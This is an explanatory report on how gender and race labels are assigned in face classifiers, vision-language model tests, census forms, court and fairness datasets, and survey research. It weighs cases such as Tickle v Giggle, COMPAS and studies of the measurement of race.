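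Besides classifying faces, most of the services could tag a picture with any of a long list of labels, each with its own score, so one picture could receive several gendered labels or none. Clarifai's gender classifier gave one photo of a young woman beside a statue a score of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. Its tagging tool gave the same photo 0.904 for "girl" and 0.91 for "boy". A developer who reads only the classifier's final answer sees "female", while the separate tag scores at least show that the result is unclear.

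Tagging still used binary gender categories, however. Scheuerman and colleagues found labels for "man" and "woman" but none for "trans man", and IBM's tags included "women's shorts". Microsoft tagged one woman in a red dress as "woman", "girl", "lady" and "man". Feature tags are not necessarily neutral either, since an advertiser can still treat everyone tagged "make-up" as a woman.

### When a model does not have to choose

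Vision-language models can describe a picture in ordinary sentences, so they don't need to mention gender. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested whether four such models would guess a gender that the picture did not show. They used an image generator to make 60 pictures of figures with missing or hidden faces for each of 15 occupations, and a human annotator removed any with visible signs of gender.

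In one prompt, the researchers asked each model to describe what the person was doing. In the other, they told it to guess, in one word, whether the person was male or female. The table shows the range across the four models for five of the occupations.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | No gender mentioned in open description | "Male" when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 98–100% | 100% |
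| Delivery driver | 7.7% | 20–100% | 100% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 92–100% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 65–100% | 88–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 92–100% | 12–40% |

Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when they could describe the picture freely. The fourth, LLaVA, accounts for all the low figures in the third column. It called 80% of the delivery drivers male without being asked about gender. When they had to choose a gender, all four models usually answered "male", even for hairdressers, 92% of whom are women in the United States. Makeup artist was the only occupation for which every model mostly answered "female". The results were similar for real photographs of construction workers and nurses.

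Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined how the models represented the pictures internally. A model turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. For each patch, the researchers found the 20 gendered words, such as "father" or "wife", whose numbers were closest to the patch's, and averaged them, counting each female word as +1 and each male word as −1. For florists and hairdressers, this score leaned female in the middle layers but dropped before the final layer, and the models answered "male".

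Clothing affected the score as well. In one of the models, changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female score, and giving a construction worker a pink hat roughly halved the male score. Software this sensitive to the colour of clothing might well misclassify people who don't dress as others expect of their gender. The experiment included no trans people, so it didn't test whether this happens to them more often. It also couldn't measure an error rate, because the faceless figures have no gender. The results only show which gender the models assign by default.

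For non-binary people, the difference between the prompts matters more than the male default. Depending on the developer's prompt, the same model can write "a person is arranging flowers", which misgenders nobody, or be limited by the forced prompt to the same two answers as the older classifiers. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

### A train ticket and a selfie check

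Documented uses of gender recognition on the public are less common than proposals for them. One was in Berlin on Equal Pay Day, 18 March 2019. The city's transport company, BVG, sold women a ticket at a 21% discount, matching the gap between men's and women's average pay in Germany. Euronews (2019) reported that men had to pay the full fare or risk a fine. The campaign's entry on the advertising awards site Love the Work describes a modified ticket machine in Alexanderplatz station that used gender recognition technology.

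The software had little effect on who got the discount, because women could buy the ticket at every BVG machine in the metropolitan area, according to LBBOnline's *Transport company highlights gender pay gap with world's first women's ticket*. A woman misclassified as a man by the camera at Alexanderplatz could presumably have used another machine. The case shows that a public company was willing to tie a price to gender recognition, but it is weak evidence of harm.

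Tickle's case against Giggle, the women-only app, is much better documented because it went to trial and then to appeal. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2024), the judge found that new users had to upload a selfie, which software from the company Kairos classified as female or male. Scheuerman and colleagues included Kairos among the ten services they examined, but did not test it on their photos. Sall Grover, Giggle's founder, testified that she had chosen a setting of 94% accuracy, below the maximum, so that the software would not reject women because of a poor picture. Customers can normally choose the confidence score at which the software accepts a face, not its accuracy.

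Grover herself most likely overruled the software and blocked Tickle in 2021. She looked through the selfies of people it had let in and blocked anyone who appeared male to her. Greater accuracy would not have helped Tickle, because Grover does not accept that someone whose sex at birth was male can be a woman.

Giggle's software may still have wrongly rejected other women. People it rejected saw only a message to try again, and Giggle received no notification. Some emailed to complain, but Grover testified that the company routinely deleted messages or left them unread because it received so many abusive ones. Nobody knows how many women, trans or not, the software wrongly rejected.

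The trial judge found that Giggle and Grover had indirectly discriminated against Tickle by requiring users to look like women who are not trans, and awarded her A$10,000. On appeal, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), three judges found that blocking her and refusing to let her back in were both acts of direct discrimination, and raised the award to A$20,000. Watson (2026), in *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case*, reported that Australia's highest court declined to hear a further appeal that September, which ended the case.

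The appeal ruling may matter for gender recognition even though the software had classified Tickle as a woman. Australian law defines gender identity to include a person's appearance, and the judges held that Grover could discriminate directly without knowing that Tickle was trans. A classifier also has no information about whether someone is trans and relies only on appearance. But the judges ruled on a human decision, and Giggle had not relied on the law's general exemptions, such as the one for services that only one sex can use. An Australian court could still reach a different result if a company let software alone reject a trans woman.

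## How a person's race gets recorded in a dataset

American census takers judged people's race by looking at them for well over a century, and many people who build datasets still do. A race label usually enters a dataset in one of three ways: someone ticks a box on an official form, a researcher copies an entry from an institution's records, or a stranger or a model decides from a photograph. The resulting columns look alike even though they record different things.

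### From the doorstep to the form

The US census has recorded race since 1790. According to PRB's *Changing Race and Ethnicity Questions on the U.S. Census Form*, census takers who went door to door classified most people by observation through the 1950 census. In 1920 they chose from White, Black, Mulatto, Chinese, Japanese, American Indian, Filipino, "Hindu" (for Asian Indians of any religion) and Other.

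People could first select their own race in the 1960 US census, according to the Pew Research Center. It was also the first census to rely mainly on forms sent by post. The Census Bureau's *About the 1960 Decennial Census* describes how householders filled in the form and kept it until an enumerator collected it. One person often answered for the whole household, so many of these answers were not strictly self-reports. Federal statisticians now use the term proxy reporting when someone answers on behalf of a person they know.

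Since 1977, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has set the minimum list of race categories for federal agencies, largely because new civil rights laws required consistent data. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) and the latest standard, OMB (2024).

| Version | Minimum categories | People with more than one background |
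|---|---|---|
| 1977 | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White; and, as an ethnicity, Hispanic or not | One category |
| 1997 | As in 1977, but with Asian separate from Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | One or more races |
| 2024 | One list of seven: the five races of 1997, plus Hispanic or Latino, and Middle Eastern or North African (previously part of White) | One or more categories |

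The 1977 version also let agencies merge race and ethnicity into one list of five groups, the list Hanna and colleagues describe. For people of mixed background, it called for "the category which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community". So even people who filled in the form themselves were supposed to report how others saw them. The 1997 revision made self-identification the preferred method but still allowed an observer to decide where that was more practical.

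Changes in how race data is collected and processed can greatly alter the counts. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that the number of Americans recorded with two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9% of the population) in 2010 to 33.8 million (10.2%) in 2020. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing. A researcher who compared the two years without accounting for this would overestimate how much the population had changed.

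### The 2024 revision

OMB revised its standard in 2024 mainly because the old questions did not work for many Latinos. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of the people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, over 23 million, either gave no race or fell under "Some Other Race" alone. The new standard replaces the separate questions on race and ethnicity with one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and "Hispanic or Latino" counts as a complete answer. It also requires agencies to collect more detailed categories, such as Haitian or Vietnamese, unless OMB grants an exemption. OMB describes the categories as sociopolitical constructs and does not attempt to define race biologically.

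The evidence for the new combined question comes mostly from a 2015 Census Bureau test on a sample of 1.2 million homes, with about 75,000 follow-up interviews. The combined question drastically reduced how often Latinos chose "Some Other Race". Critics feared that it would also hide Afro-Latinos, who might tick only "Hispanic or Latino". The test found no significant difference in the estimated number of Afro-Latinos. But in separate interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question, although they had selected both "Hispanic or Latino" and Black when they were recruited. This shows that a person's self-classified race can change with the form, though the interviews can't establish how common this is in the population.

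People also disagreed about who belonged in the Middle Eastern or North African category. Some members of the public wanted it to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people. When the 2015 test offered the category, 12.6% of Armenian respondents, 8.0% of Sudanese respondents and no Somali respondents chose it. The final standard lists "Somali" as an example under Black or African American.

The revised standard remains in force, but much of the government has yet to apply it. OMB (2025) confirmed that the provisions were still in effect but postponed two dates, and OMB (2026) gave agencies until March 28, 2027 to submit their plans. Agencies now have until September 28, 2029 to change existing forms, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), though the Congressional Research Service still gives the original date, six months earlier.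 Some agencies have already changed their surveys, but in May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped plans for a 2027 revision of its largest survey, the American Community Survey.

Until census forms include the new Middle Eastern or North African category, the Census Bureau will keep counting people who write "Lebanese" or "Egyptian" as White. That makes it hard to say how many people the category would cover. Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, estimates 3.1 million in 2024 based on ancestry alone, and 5.2 million when birthplace, language, family relationships and race also count. An audit that takes its groups from current census data cannot show whether a system treats any of these people differently from other people counted as White.

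### Copying a label from a record

In September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) proposed dropping the race question from the 2030 census, arguing that the count "should be colorblind" and that questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race" could distort it. The bureau also expects that a shorter form would encourage more people to respond and that greater use of government records would reduce the need for some questions. The American Community Survey could still include a race question.

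Civil rights advocates object that the government, rather than the person, would then determine someone's race. The bureau already combines government and other records to assign race and ethnicity in some of its work, but Contreras notes that the proposal leaves open whether this would replace people's own answers in 2030. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports nearly 150,000 public comments, most of them opposed. The comments are a poor measure of opinion on the race question because commenters are not a representative sample, and many may have been objecting to another part of the proposal, which would exclude many noncitizens from the count that decides each state's seats in Congress.

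Federal statisticians use the term "record matching" for taking a person's race from existing records. This can save people from answering the same question repeatedly, and for historical data it may be the only option. But whoever made the original entry may have asked the person, asked a relative or guessed, and the copied value does not show which.

One of the most widely used datasets in fairness research concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated a higher risk. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) used the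 sheriff's office's own racial classification. Its categories were Black, White, Hispanic, Asian and Native American, and 343 people were marked "Other".

They did not report how the sheriff's office assigned those labels, and nobody seems to have established it since. A defendant may have answered a question at the jail, an officer may have judged by appearance, or a clerk may have copied the entry from an earlier arrest or a driving licence. If officers judged by appearance, the column records observed race, which would suit a study of how police treat people they see as Black. It would be less useful for comparing defendants with the county's population, because race in the census is self-reported. The labels were also mutually exclusive and included "Hispanic", so a Black Latino man could be counted as Black or Hispanic but not both.

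This uncertainty does not make ProPublica's finding wrong. If officers had mixed up Black and White defendants at random, the measured gap between the two groups would be smaller than the true one. Errors that depended on a defendant's criminal record or neighbourhood could have shifted the result in either direction, but there is no evidence that they did. The results for small groups are less certain. Only a few dozen people in the main analysis were Asian or Native American, so a handful of wrong labels could change their error rates considerably.

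### Lists for faces

When a face image collected from the web has no record of the person's race, researchers usually have someone judge it from the picture. They also choose which racial categories to use. FairFace has seven, and crowd workers supplied the labels. UTKFace, another popular collection, has five, which an algorithm estimated and a human annotator checked. Racial Faces in the Wild, a common test set for face recognition, has four. It used recorded nationality to select Asian and Indian celebrities, and commercial face analysis software for the other two groups.

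New lists continue to appear. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026) used only three groups in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, which tested software that works out where a person is looking. The table compares these lists with the one Girrbach and colleagues used for the web images of LAION-400M.

| Labels | Groups |
|---|---|
| FairFace | White, Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian, Middle Eastern |
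| UTKFace | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Others |
| Racial Faces in the Wild | Caucasian, African, Asian, Indian |
| LAION-400M | White, Black, Hispanic, East Asian, Southeast Asian, South Asian, Middle Eastern, "unclear" |
| Gaze study | Caucasian, Asian, Afro-American, "Unsure" |

A woman whose parents came from Lebanon counts as White under current census rules and would count as Middle Eastern or North African under the 2024 standard. FairFace has a Middle Eastern group, while UTKFace was designed to put her under "Others". Racial Faces in the Wild has neither category, so she would have to be labeled Caucasian or left out. Each label follows from the list of categories used, so none is simply a mistake. But an error rate for "White" or "Caucasian" faces describes a somewhat different set of people in each dataset.

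The gaze study shows how labels pass from one dataset to another. Akgül and colleagues used two collections that had no race labels, so they first ran the FairFace model on each person's face. A human annotator then changed the label if the model had made "an apparent mistake", marked the person "Unsure" if it was unclear whether the model was right, and otherwise kept the model's label. FairFace also has an Indian category, which is not in the three-group list, and the published procedure gives no rule for reassigning those faces.

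Akgül and colleagues left the "Unsure" group out of their analysis. It made up only 1% of the images in Gaze360, the smaller collection, but 8.1% of those in GazeCapture, where its 198,252 images outnumbered the 178,250 labelled Afro-American. They had a sensible reason, since an error rate for a group is hard to interpret if nobody is sure who belongs to it. But their results do not cover the people who fit the three groups least well, and a driver-monitoring system would still have to work for those people.

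Akgül and colleagues' main finding is probably still sound. The largest gap in accuracy on Gaze360 was between people labelled Caucasian and people labelled Afro-American, and annotators seldom confuse White and Black faces. They could not have found this gap without labels. The results for "Asian" are harder to interpret, because that group might contain people with origins anywhere from Japan to India.

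### One label per person

Researchers sometimes build into their mathematics the assumption that each person has only one race. A face recognition system stores each face as a template, a list of numbers from which an attacker who steals it can also infer gender and ethnicity. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to remove those two attributes while keeping the template useful for recognition. The researchers recorded each person's ethnicity as one of four groups.

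They also prove that nobody can do this perfectly. Let *R* be the template and *C* the person's recorded group. The entropy H(*C* | *R*) measures how much uncertainty about the group remains for someone who has the template. If the template identifies the person, and each person has exactly one group, then

H(*C* | *R*) = 0

because knowing who someone is settles which group they are in. A template that identifies people perfectly must therefore reveal the label as well. Öztürk and colleagues state the condition openly: the result holds when the dataset assigns labels per person. They also write that gender and ethnicity "are properties of the person".

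The proof is valid for a dataset in which every person has one fixed label, but it applies less directly to race outside the dataset. If two observers would classify the same man differently, or if he answers differently on two forms, knowing who he is is not enough to determine which label he will get. The theorem holds for whichever label the dataset's makers recorded, and an attacker who recovers that label learns how they classified him.

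### Labelling 200 million people by machine

Girrbach and colleagues had too many images for people to label. To find training examples, they linked each of their seven groups to a set of countries and related terms and searched the image captions for those words. They then sampled a million images per group for the three vision-language models to label. They kept an image only if the models agreed on a group and that group matched the caption. They took 25,000 of the remaining images per group, added 25,000 that all three models had labeled "unclear", and divided them into sets for training and testing a classifier.

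This filter makes the training labels more consistent, but it also removes people whom the models classify differently from what the caption suggests. For example, if a caption names a Latin American country and all three models classify the man in the picture as Black, he is not used as an example of "Hispanic", even if he would describe himself that way. The classifier therefore learns each group from the members who look most typical of it, according to the three models' classifications.

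The finished classifier agreed with the labels on 87.4% of the test images, and a similar gender classifier agreed on 97.2%. Both figures probably overstate how well the classifiers would do on ordinary images in LAION-400M. The test images had passed the same filter, apart from some of the gender images labelled "mixed", whereas the three models would have disagreed on many ordinary images.

Besides the disagreements over White, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, the human annotators often disagreed with one another over who was East Asian or Southeast Asian, Black or Latino, and Middle Eastern or South Asian. The classifier disagreed with the annotators over much the same pairs. The groups in each pair come from neighbouring regions or have overlapping skin tones, so better software may not help much. Girrbach and colleagues say agreement was higher in their check than in other studies because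 they had used the classifier's own labels to select the images.

The "unclear" option is an improvement on FairFace, whose workers had to pick a race for every face. The classifier used it more often than the human annotators did, which the researchers preferred to overconfident guesses. But "unclear" is meant for pictures that show too little, such as a person seen from behind, not for people of mixed background. The classifier would have to label the person with a Filipino mother and a Venezuelan father as Southeast Asian, Hispanic or some other single group, or else label a clear photograph "unclear".

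The researchers tried accepting a race label only when the classifier's score was above a threshold. This made the labels more precise but increased the share of people labelled White. The threshold did not affect their conclusions, so they kept the original labels.

Labels based on appearance are defensible here because Girrbach and colleagues wanted to know what image models might learn from LAION-400M. Those models are trained on the same pictures and captions, without access to anyone's sense of their own identity. Using the labels, the researchers found that people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. However, the race classifier labels the whole visible person, not just the face. They found that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when a person was mostly hidden. If the race classifier does the same, some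 of the association could come from how people were dressed or where they were photographed. Girrbach and colleagues release the labels only on request and say that they do not want to draw conclusions about individuals.

### How researchers explain their choices

Girrbach and colleagues are unusually open about their procedure. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined how the makers of 92 image databases used for facial analysis had defined and annotated race and gender. Most of the databases included no source for their definitions, and those with race or gender labels rarely included a description of how the labels were assigned. Scheuerman and colleagues concluded that the makers presented race and gender as insignificant, indisputable and apolitical.

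Datasets can use the same name for a racial category and mean different things by it, which makes it more important that they explain their categories. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) took four face datasets with similar racial categories, including FairFace and Racial Faces in the Wild, and trained classifiers on the labels of each. Each classifier learned its own dataset's idea of race, so the researchers could compare the datasets by running all the classifiers on the same faces. They found that the datasets had substantially different racial systems despite the similar names, and that some categories were less consistent than others. They also found evidence that the categories followed stereotypes and left out ethnic groups that did not match them. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the photographs, such as lighting or pose, rather than in how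 people labelled them.

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, analysed 60 papers published from 2018 to 2020 at FAccT, the main conference on algorithmic fairness. Even in this field, few papers explicitly described how they had chosen their racial categories, and fewer still justified the choice. Some used more than one idea of race within a single analysis. The categories often resembled those in American law, but the study found that the values of academic computer science influenced them just as much.

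Fairness researchers could document the source of race labels much better with little extra work. The 2024 federal standard already requires agencies that publish survey statistics to record whether each race label came from the person, a proxy, an existing record or an observer, and how the agency filled in missing answers. Agencies must also make this information available to anyone who uses the data. A face dataset could include the same information in one extra column.

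## The different things that race can mean in a measurement

A police officer, a hospital clerk and a census form can each record a different race for the same man without anyone making a mistake, because each measures something different. Hanna and colleagues base much of their criticism of fairness research on this point. They regard race as several related measurements rather than one fixed attribute, and also as something institutions produce.

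### An attribute or a relation

Hanna and colleagues distinguish operationalising race as a variable from using that variable in a formula. Fairness researchers have worked hard on the formulas but, with few exceptions, have paid little attention to where the variable comes from.

Their larger claim about what race is draws on the sociologists Omi and Winant's idea of a racial project, an effort that both gives racial differences a meaning and distributes resources along racial lines. One of their examples is American citizenship law. A law of 1790 restricted naturalisation to "any alien, being a free white person", so people who wanted to become citizens had to argue that they were white, and who counted as white changed with those arguments. Before 1952, people could cite Iranians as an example for or against a claim to be white. Whether an immigrant was white, and what rights followed,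 depended partly on institutions.

Whether researchers treat race as an attribute or as a relation affects how they interpret a disparity. Suppose a risk tool gives Black defendants higher scores than White defendants. A researcher who treats race as an attribute will tend to ask what about Black defendants raises their scores, while one who treats it as a relation will ask what police, courts and landlords do to people they classify as Black, and how the results get into the data. Hanna and colleagues point to health researchers who have moved from studying the effects of race to studying the effects of racism.

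They also describe a long argument about whether race can be a cause. To find out whether race caused a rejection, a researcher would ideally compare two applicants who are identical except for their race. But race affects where people live, study and work, so it may make no sense to imagine such a pair. Sen and Wasow, whom they cite, treat race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which a researcher can vary. Although researchers can't randomly assign an applicant's race, they can randomly assign the name on an application and compare the replies. Kohler-Hausmann, whom they also cite, doubts that even this isolates the effect of race, but grants that such studies can sometimes support an ethical judgement about what employers do.

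### Roth's dimensions and one invented person

To measure race in practice, Hanna and colleagues adapt a scheme from the sociologist Wendy Roth. In *The multiple dimensions of race* (2016), Roth argues that scholars use the word "race" for several correlated variables, and that which one they choose can significantly change what they find about inequality.

Suppose the person in the FairFace photograph, who has a Filipino mother and a Venezuelan father, is called Ari Mendoza. The table lists the version of the dimensions that Hanna and colleagues use, with a plausible value for Ari on each.

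| Dimension | How to measure it | Outcomes it may suit | Ari's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open question, with no list of answers | Voting, political mobilisation, social networks, attitudes | "Filipino and Venezuelan" |
| Self-classification | Closed question on a form | Population change, vital statistics, disease rates | Asian, and "yes" to Hispanic |
| Observed race, by appearance | An observer classifies at first sight | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places | Asian |
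| Observed race, by interaction | An observer classifies after a conversation or survey | Discrimination in jobs and housing, or because of accent | Hispanic |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination, how people come to identify | Hispanic |
| Phenotype | Rating of skin colour, hair, nose, lips or eyes | Discrimination, segregation, criminal justice, health care | Medium-brown skin, straight black hair |

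Ari reports both racial identity, by answering an open question, and self-classification, by choosing from someone else's list. The US census switched from observed race to self-classification when forms replaced doorstep observation, so its earlier and later counts measure different things. Observed race can change within minutes, as when a stranger on a train thinks Ari is Asian, then hears Ari speak Spanish on the phone and thinks Ari is Hispanic. Reflected race is the race Ari believes others see. Because most people Ari talks to know the surname Mendoza, Ari assumes that strangers also see a Hispanic person, but many do not.

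Roth's original list also includes racial ancestry, which Hanna and colleagues leave out because of the objections to using "race" for genetic ancestry.

Suppose a police officer stops Ari in the street. To find out whether officers stop people because of their race, a researcher needs to know what race the officer perceived before the stop, in this case Asian. Many studies count everyone who answers "yes" to the Hispanic question as Hispanic, whatever race they also tick. If such a study used Ari's own answers, it would add this stop to the Hispanic total even though the officer never thought Ari was Hispanic. The officer's record of Ari's race can also be unreliable, because the officer is the person under investigation and may write it down only after talking to Ari or reading a driving licence.

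A recruiter who reads Ari Mendoza's résumé sees no photo, only a surname, a degree and the words "fluent Spanish", and will probably think "Hispanic". A researcher could obtain this label by asking several people to guess an applicant's race from the résumé alone. Mendoza is also a common surname in the Philippines, so the guess misses half of Ari's background, but it still captures the impression the recruiter reacted to. Screening software trained on recruiters' past decisions may mark applicants down for the same surnames and languages as those recruiters did, even if it never guesses anyone's race.

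Health statistics need Ari's self-classification, mainly so that two counts match:

disease rate = cases in the group / people in the group

The population figure used to calculate a death rate usually comes from a census, in which people classify themselves. If 100,000 people classify themselves as Asian and 500 of them die in a year, the death rate is 500 per 100,000. If clerks put 50 of the dead in other groups because of their surnames or looks, the published rate falls to 450, although the same number of people died. Hanna and colleagues note that Roth cites several studies in which people's own answers differed from their medical records or death certificates. A study of whether doctors treat Asian patients worse would need observed race, because doctors respond to the race they perceive.

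The scheme narrows the choice but does not always settle it. Hanna and colleagues list the same outcomes for observed race in general as for phenotype, so a researcher who studies segregation cannot tell from the list which to use. The dimensions also do not fully answer the objection that race is a product of institutions. Every value in the last column describes Ari, and a dataset that held all six would still have one row per person. Observed race comes closest to a relation, since it requires an observer and a setting. To capture what institutions do, a researcher would need further variables, such as how heavily police patrol Ari's street.

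### Evidence that the choice matters

Howell and Emerson (2017), in *So What "Should" We Use?*, tested five ways of recording race on a 2006 national survey that deliberately included extra Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents. Contexts' *Measuring Race to Measure Inequality* describes the five:

- the census list of seven categories, which does not treat Hispanic as a race
- the same list with Hispanic added
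- a "pentagon" of White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American
- a three-way division into Whites, "Honorary Whites" and "Collective Black"
- a skin colour rating

Howell and Emerson asked how well each version predicted household income, education and self-rated health. They compared the versions in pairs with the Vuong test, a method for judging which of two statistical models makes the observed data more probable. The pentagon did best overall, and the skin colour rating did worst.

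This study supports only part of the argument for which Hanna and colleagues cite it. Four of the five versions are different ways of grouping racial and ethnic categories, so the study mostly compares taxonomies, not Roth's dimensions. Howell and Emerson also recommend the pentagon for research on racial inequality generally, whereas Hanna and colleagues want the measure to depend on the outcome. The version that best predicts income is not necessarily the most valid, because adding people's job titles to a race variable could improve its predictions without making it a better measure of race.

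Saperstein (2006), in *Double-Checking the Race Box*, compared observed and self-reported race in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and found that the two gave substantively different results when used to explain income inequality. People whose two labels disagreed also differed from others in ways including how recently their families had immigrated, so the disagreements were not just random. Bailey, Loveman and Muniz (2012), in *Measures of “Race” and the Analysis of Racial Inequality in Brazil*, used a national survey that recorded race in six formats and found that Brazil's racial composition shifted with the format.

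The most thorough comparison is recent. Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026), in *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979, when they were aged 14 to 22. It contains four measures of race:

- a three-category label from a screening interview in 1978
- people's own account of their "origin or descent" in 1979
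- their answers in 2002 to questions like those in the census
- the interviewers' classification of them as Black, White or Other, recorded at the end of 17 interviews

Williams-Baron and Saperstein built 29 versions of these measures and used each to predict wages, salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline, separately for women and men. They scored the versions with two common formulas, in which *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates, *n* the number of people and *L* the probability the model gives to the observed data:

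AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

A lower score is better. Both formulas lower the score for a closer fit to the data and raise it for extra categories. With thousands of people, BIC's penalty for extra categories is about four times as large as the other formula's. A difference of ten points or more counts as very strong evidence for the lower-scoring model.

No measure was best in all ten comparisons. Detailed descent from 1979 had the best AIC in seven, and the 2002 answers had the best in the other three. BIC often favoured the interviewers' simpler classification. The three-category screening label never came first, and it trailed the best measure by 11 to 71 points. Yet the survey's guide recommends it, and it is the only race variable that every download includes by default. Its categories are Black, Hispanic, and neither, and many researchers rename the last one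 "White". The people who ran the survey had told interviewers to code Filipino descent as Hispanic, so Ari would have counted as Hispanic on both sides of the family.

This supports Hanna and colleagues' claim that the right measure depends on the outcome, but the measure that performed best most often was a question about descent. Descent is closer to ancestry, the dimension they left out, than to any of the six they kept. The question still relies on people's own accounts of their origins, not on a genetic test.

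Combining people's own answers with the interviewers' classification improved AIC in all ten comparisons, by five points or more in eight of them. On BIC, the best single measure did better than the combination in seven. Two of the three BIC results that favor the combination look like misprints, because the published table gives those models identical AIC and BIC scores, which is impossible under the formulas.

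When the model used only women's own answers about their race, it predicted that 29.2% of those who identified as Black had been suspended or expelled from school. Adding the interviewers' classification lowered that figure to 21.9% and gave a separate estimate of 25.4% for women whom interviewers always saw as Black. Williams-Baron and Saperstein suggest that part of the disparity reflects how teachers saw the girls. That is plausible, but the classifications came from survey interviewers, not teachers, and most date from after 1980, when the record of suspensions ends.

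A large difference in AIC can also make little practical difference. Race, however measured, explained little of the variation between individuals. Among women, the most detailed version explained 1.8% of the variation in depression scores, compared with 0.9% for the 2002 answers. The gain matters more for estimating group averages. Men who identified as Black in 2002 had a predicted unemployment rate about 26% higher than the rates predicted for men classified as Black by the screening label or the 1979 answers.

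### When social position changes the label

An observer's idea of someone's race may depend partly on how that person's life has gone. Saperstein and Penner (2016), in *Still Searching for a True Race?*, defend a finding they published in 2012, based on the same youth survey. Interviewers were less likely to classify people as White, and more likely to classify them as Black, if they had been unemployed for a long time, poor or in prison, even allowing for their earlier classification. Saperstein and Penner found a similar pattern in how people identified themselves.

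More than 20% of the sample had at least one classification that differed from their usual one. This was true of 87% of people who had reported a Hispanic origin in 1979, but only 8% of everyone else. Critics blamed the options, because interviewers could choose only Black, White or Other. Saperstein and Penner doubt that a "Hispanic" option would have solved the problem, since its boundaries with the other categories are also unclear. Either way, the classification of most people without Hispanic origins was stable for two decades, so a simple label causes less trouble for them than Ari's case might suggest.

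The main dispute is over whether ordinary recording errors could produce the link with social position. The basic model behind the finding is

log-odds(Black now) = β₀ + β₁ (Black before) + β₂ (unemployed)

where β₂ is supposed to measure how unemployment affects the racial label. Three critics, Kramer, DeFina and Hannon, argued that it might measure mistakes instead.

Gullickson's *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error* uses a simulation to show how this can happen. He created 9,000 people in an advantaged group with 10% unemployment and 1,000 in a disadvantaged group with 20%. Nobody changed group, but he recorded 1% of people, chosen at random, in the wrong group at each of two times. People who seemed to move from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one had an unemployment rate of about 11%, slightly above the 10% of those who stayed. People who seemed to move the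 other way also had a rate of about 11%, far below the 20% of those who stayed disadvantaged. Unemployment therefore appeared to push people into the disadvantaged group and keep them there. The average estimate of β₂ was 0.40, which means that unemployment seemed to raise the odds of a disadvantaged label by about half, although its true effect was zero.

Gullickson also tested a fixed-effects model, which compares each person only with themselves at another time. The false effect disappeared, averaging −0.003. Gullickson discloses that Saperstein and Penner are his friends and that he has written with Saperstein.

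Saperstein and Penner's own simulations had mixed results. For people identifying themselves as Black, the β₂ for unemployment in the real data was 0.76, and random error produced a value that large only 2% of the time. For interviewers classifying people as Black, the real figure was 0.32, and random error alone produced an average of 0.33. They conclude that the critique does not show error to be the only explanation. That is fair for self-identification, but in their simulation random error could account for the whole effect for interviewers' use of "Black". In their favour, the results barely changed when they removed one-off discrepancies, such as a single "Other" in a run of "White", which are the most likely to be mistakes.

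The fixed-effects results are weaker than the original ones. Of 32 estimates for unemployment, 28 pointed in the expected direction and ten were at least marginally significant. But these estimates come from eight overlapping samples, so they are not independent tests. Poverty, if anything, made interviewers more likely to classify the same person as White.

Hannon and DeFina (2016), in *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?*, reanalysed Saperstein and Penner's earlier paper on prison. They found that interviewers were no more likely to classify someone as Black when they met that person in jail or prison. Of the 620 respondents who were ever incarcerated, 61 had a lower share of White classifications in their prison interviews than before their first incarceration, and another 61 had a higher share. Saperstein and Penner replied by pointing to another survey, in which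 men who reported an arrest were more likely to be classified as Black afterwards, even when each man was compared only with himself.

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment that Saperstein and Penner ran with Freeman and others in 2011. Participants sorted faces as Black or White with a computer mouse. The same faces appeared sometimes in a business suit and sometimes in a janitor's coveralls, and the clothes changed how participants classified some of them. Even when participants chose "White" for a face above coveralls, they moved the mouse closer to the "Black" button on the way. The experiment shows that signs of status can affect a quick judgement of race, though not that unemployment changes how people see someone for years. Annotators who label photographs also make quick judgements, often with the clothes in view.

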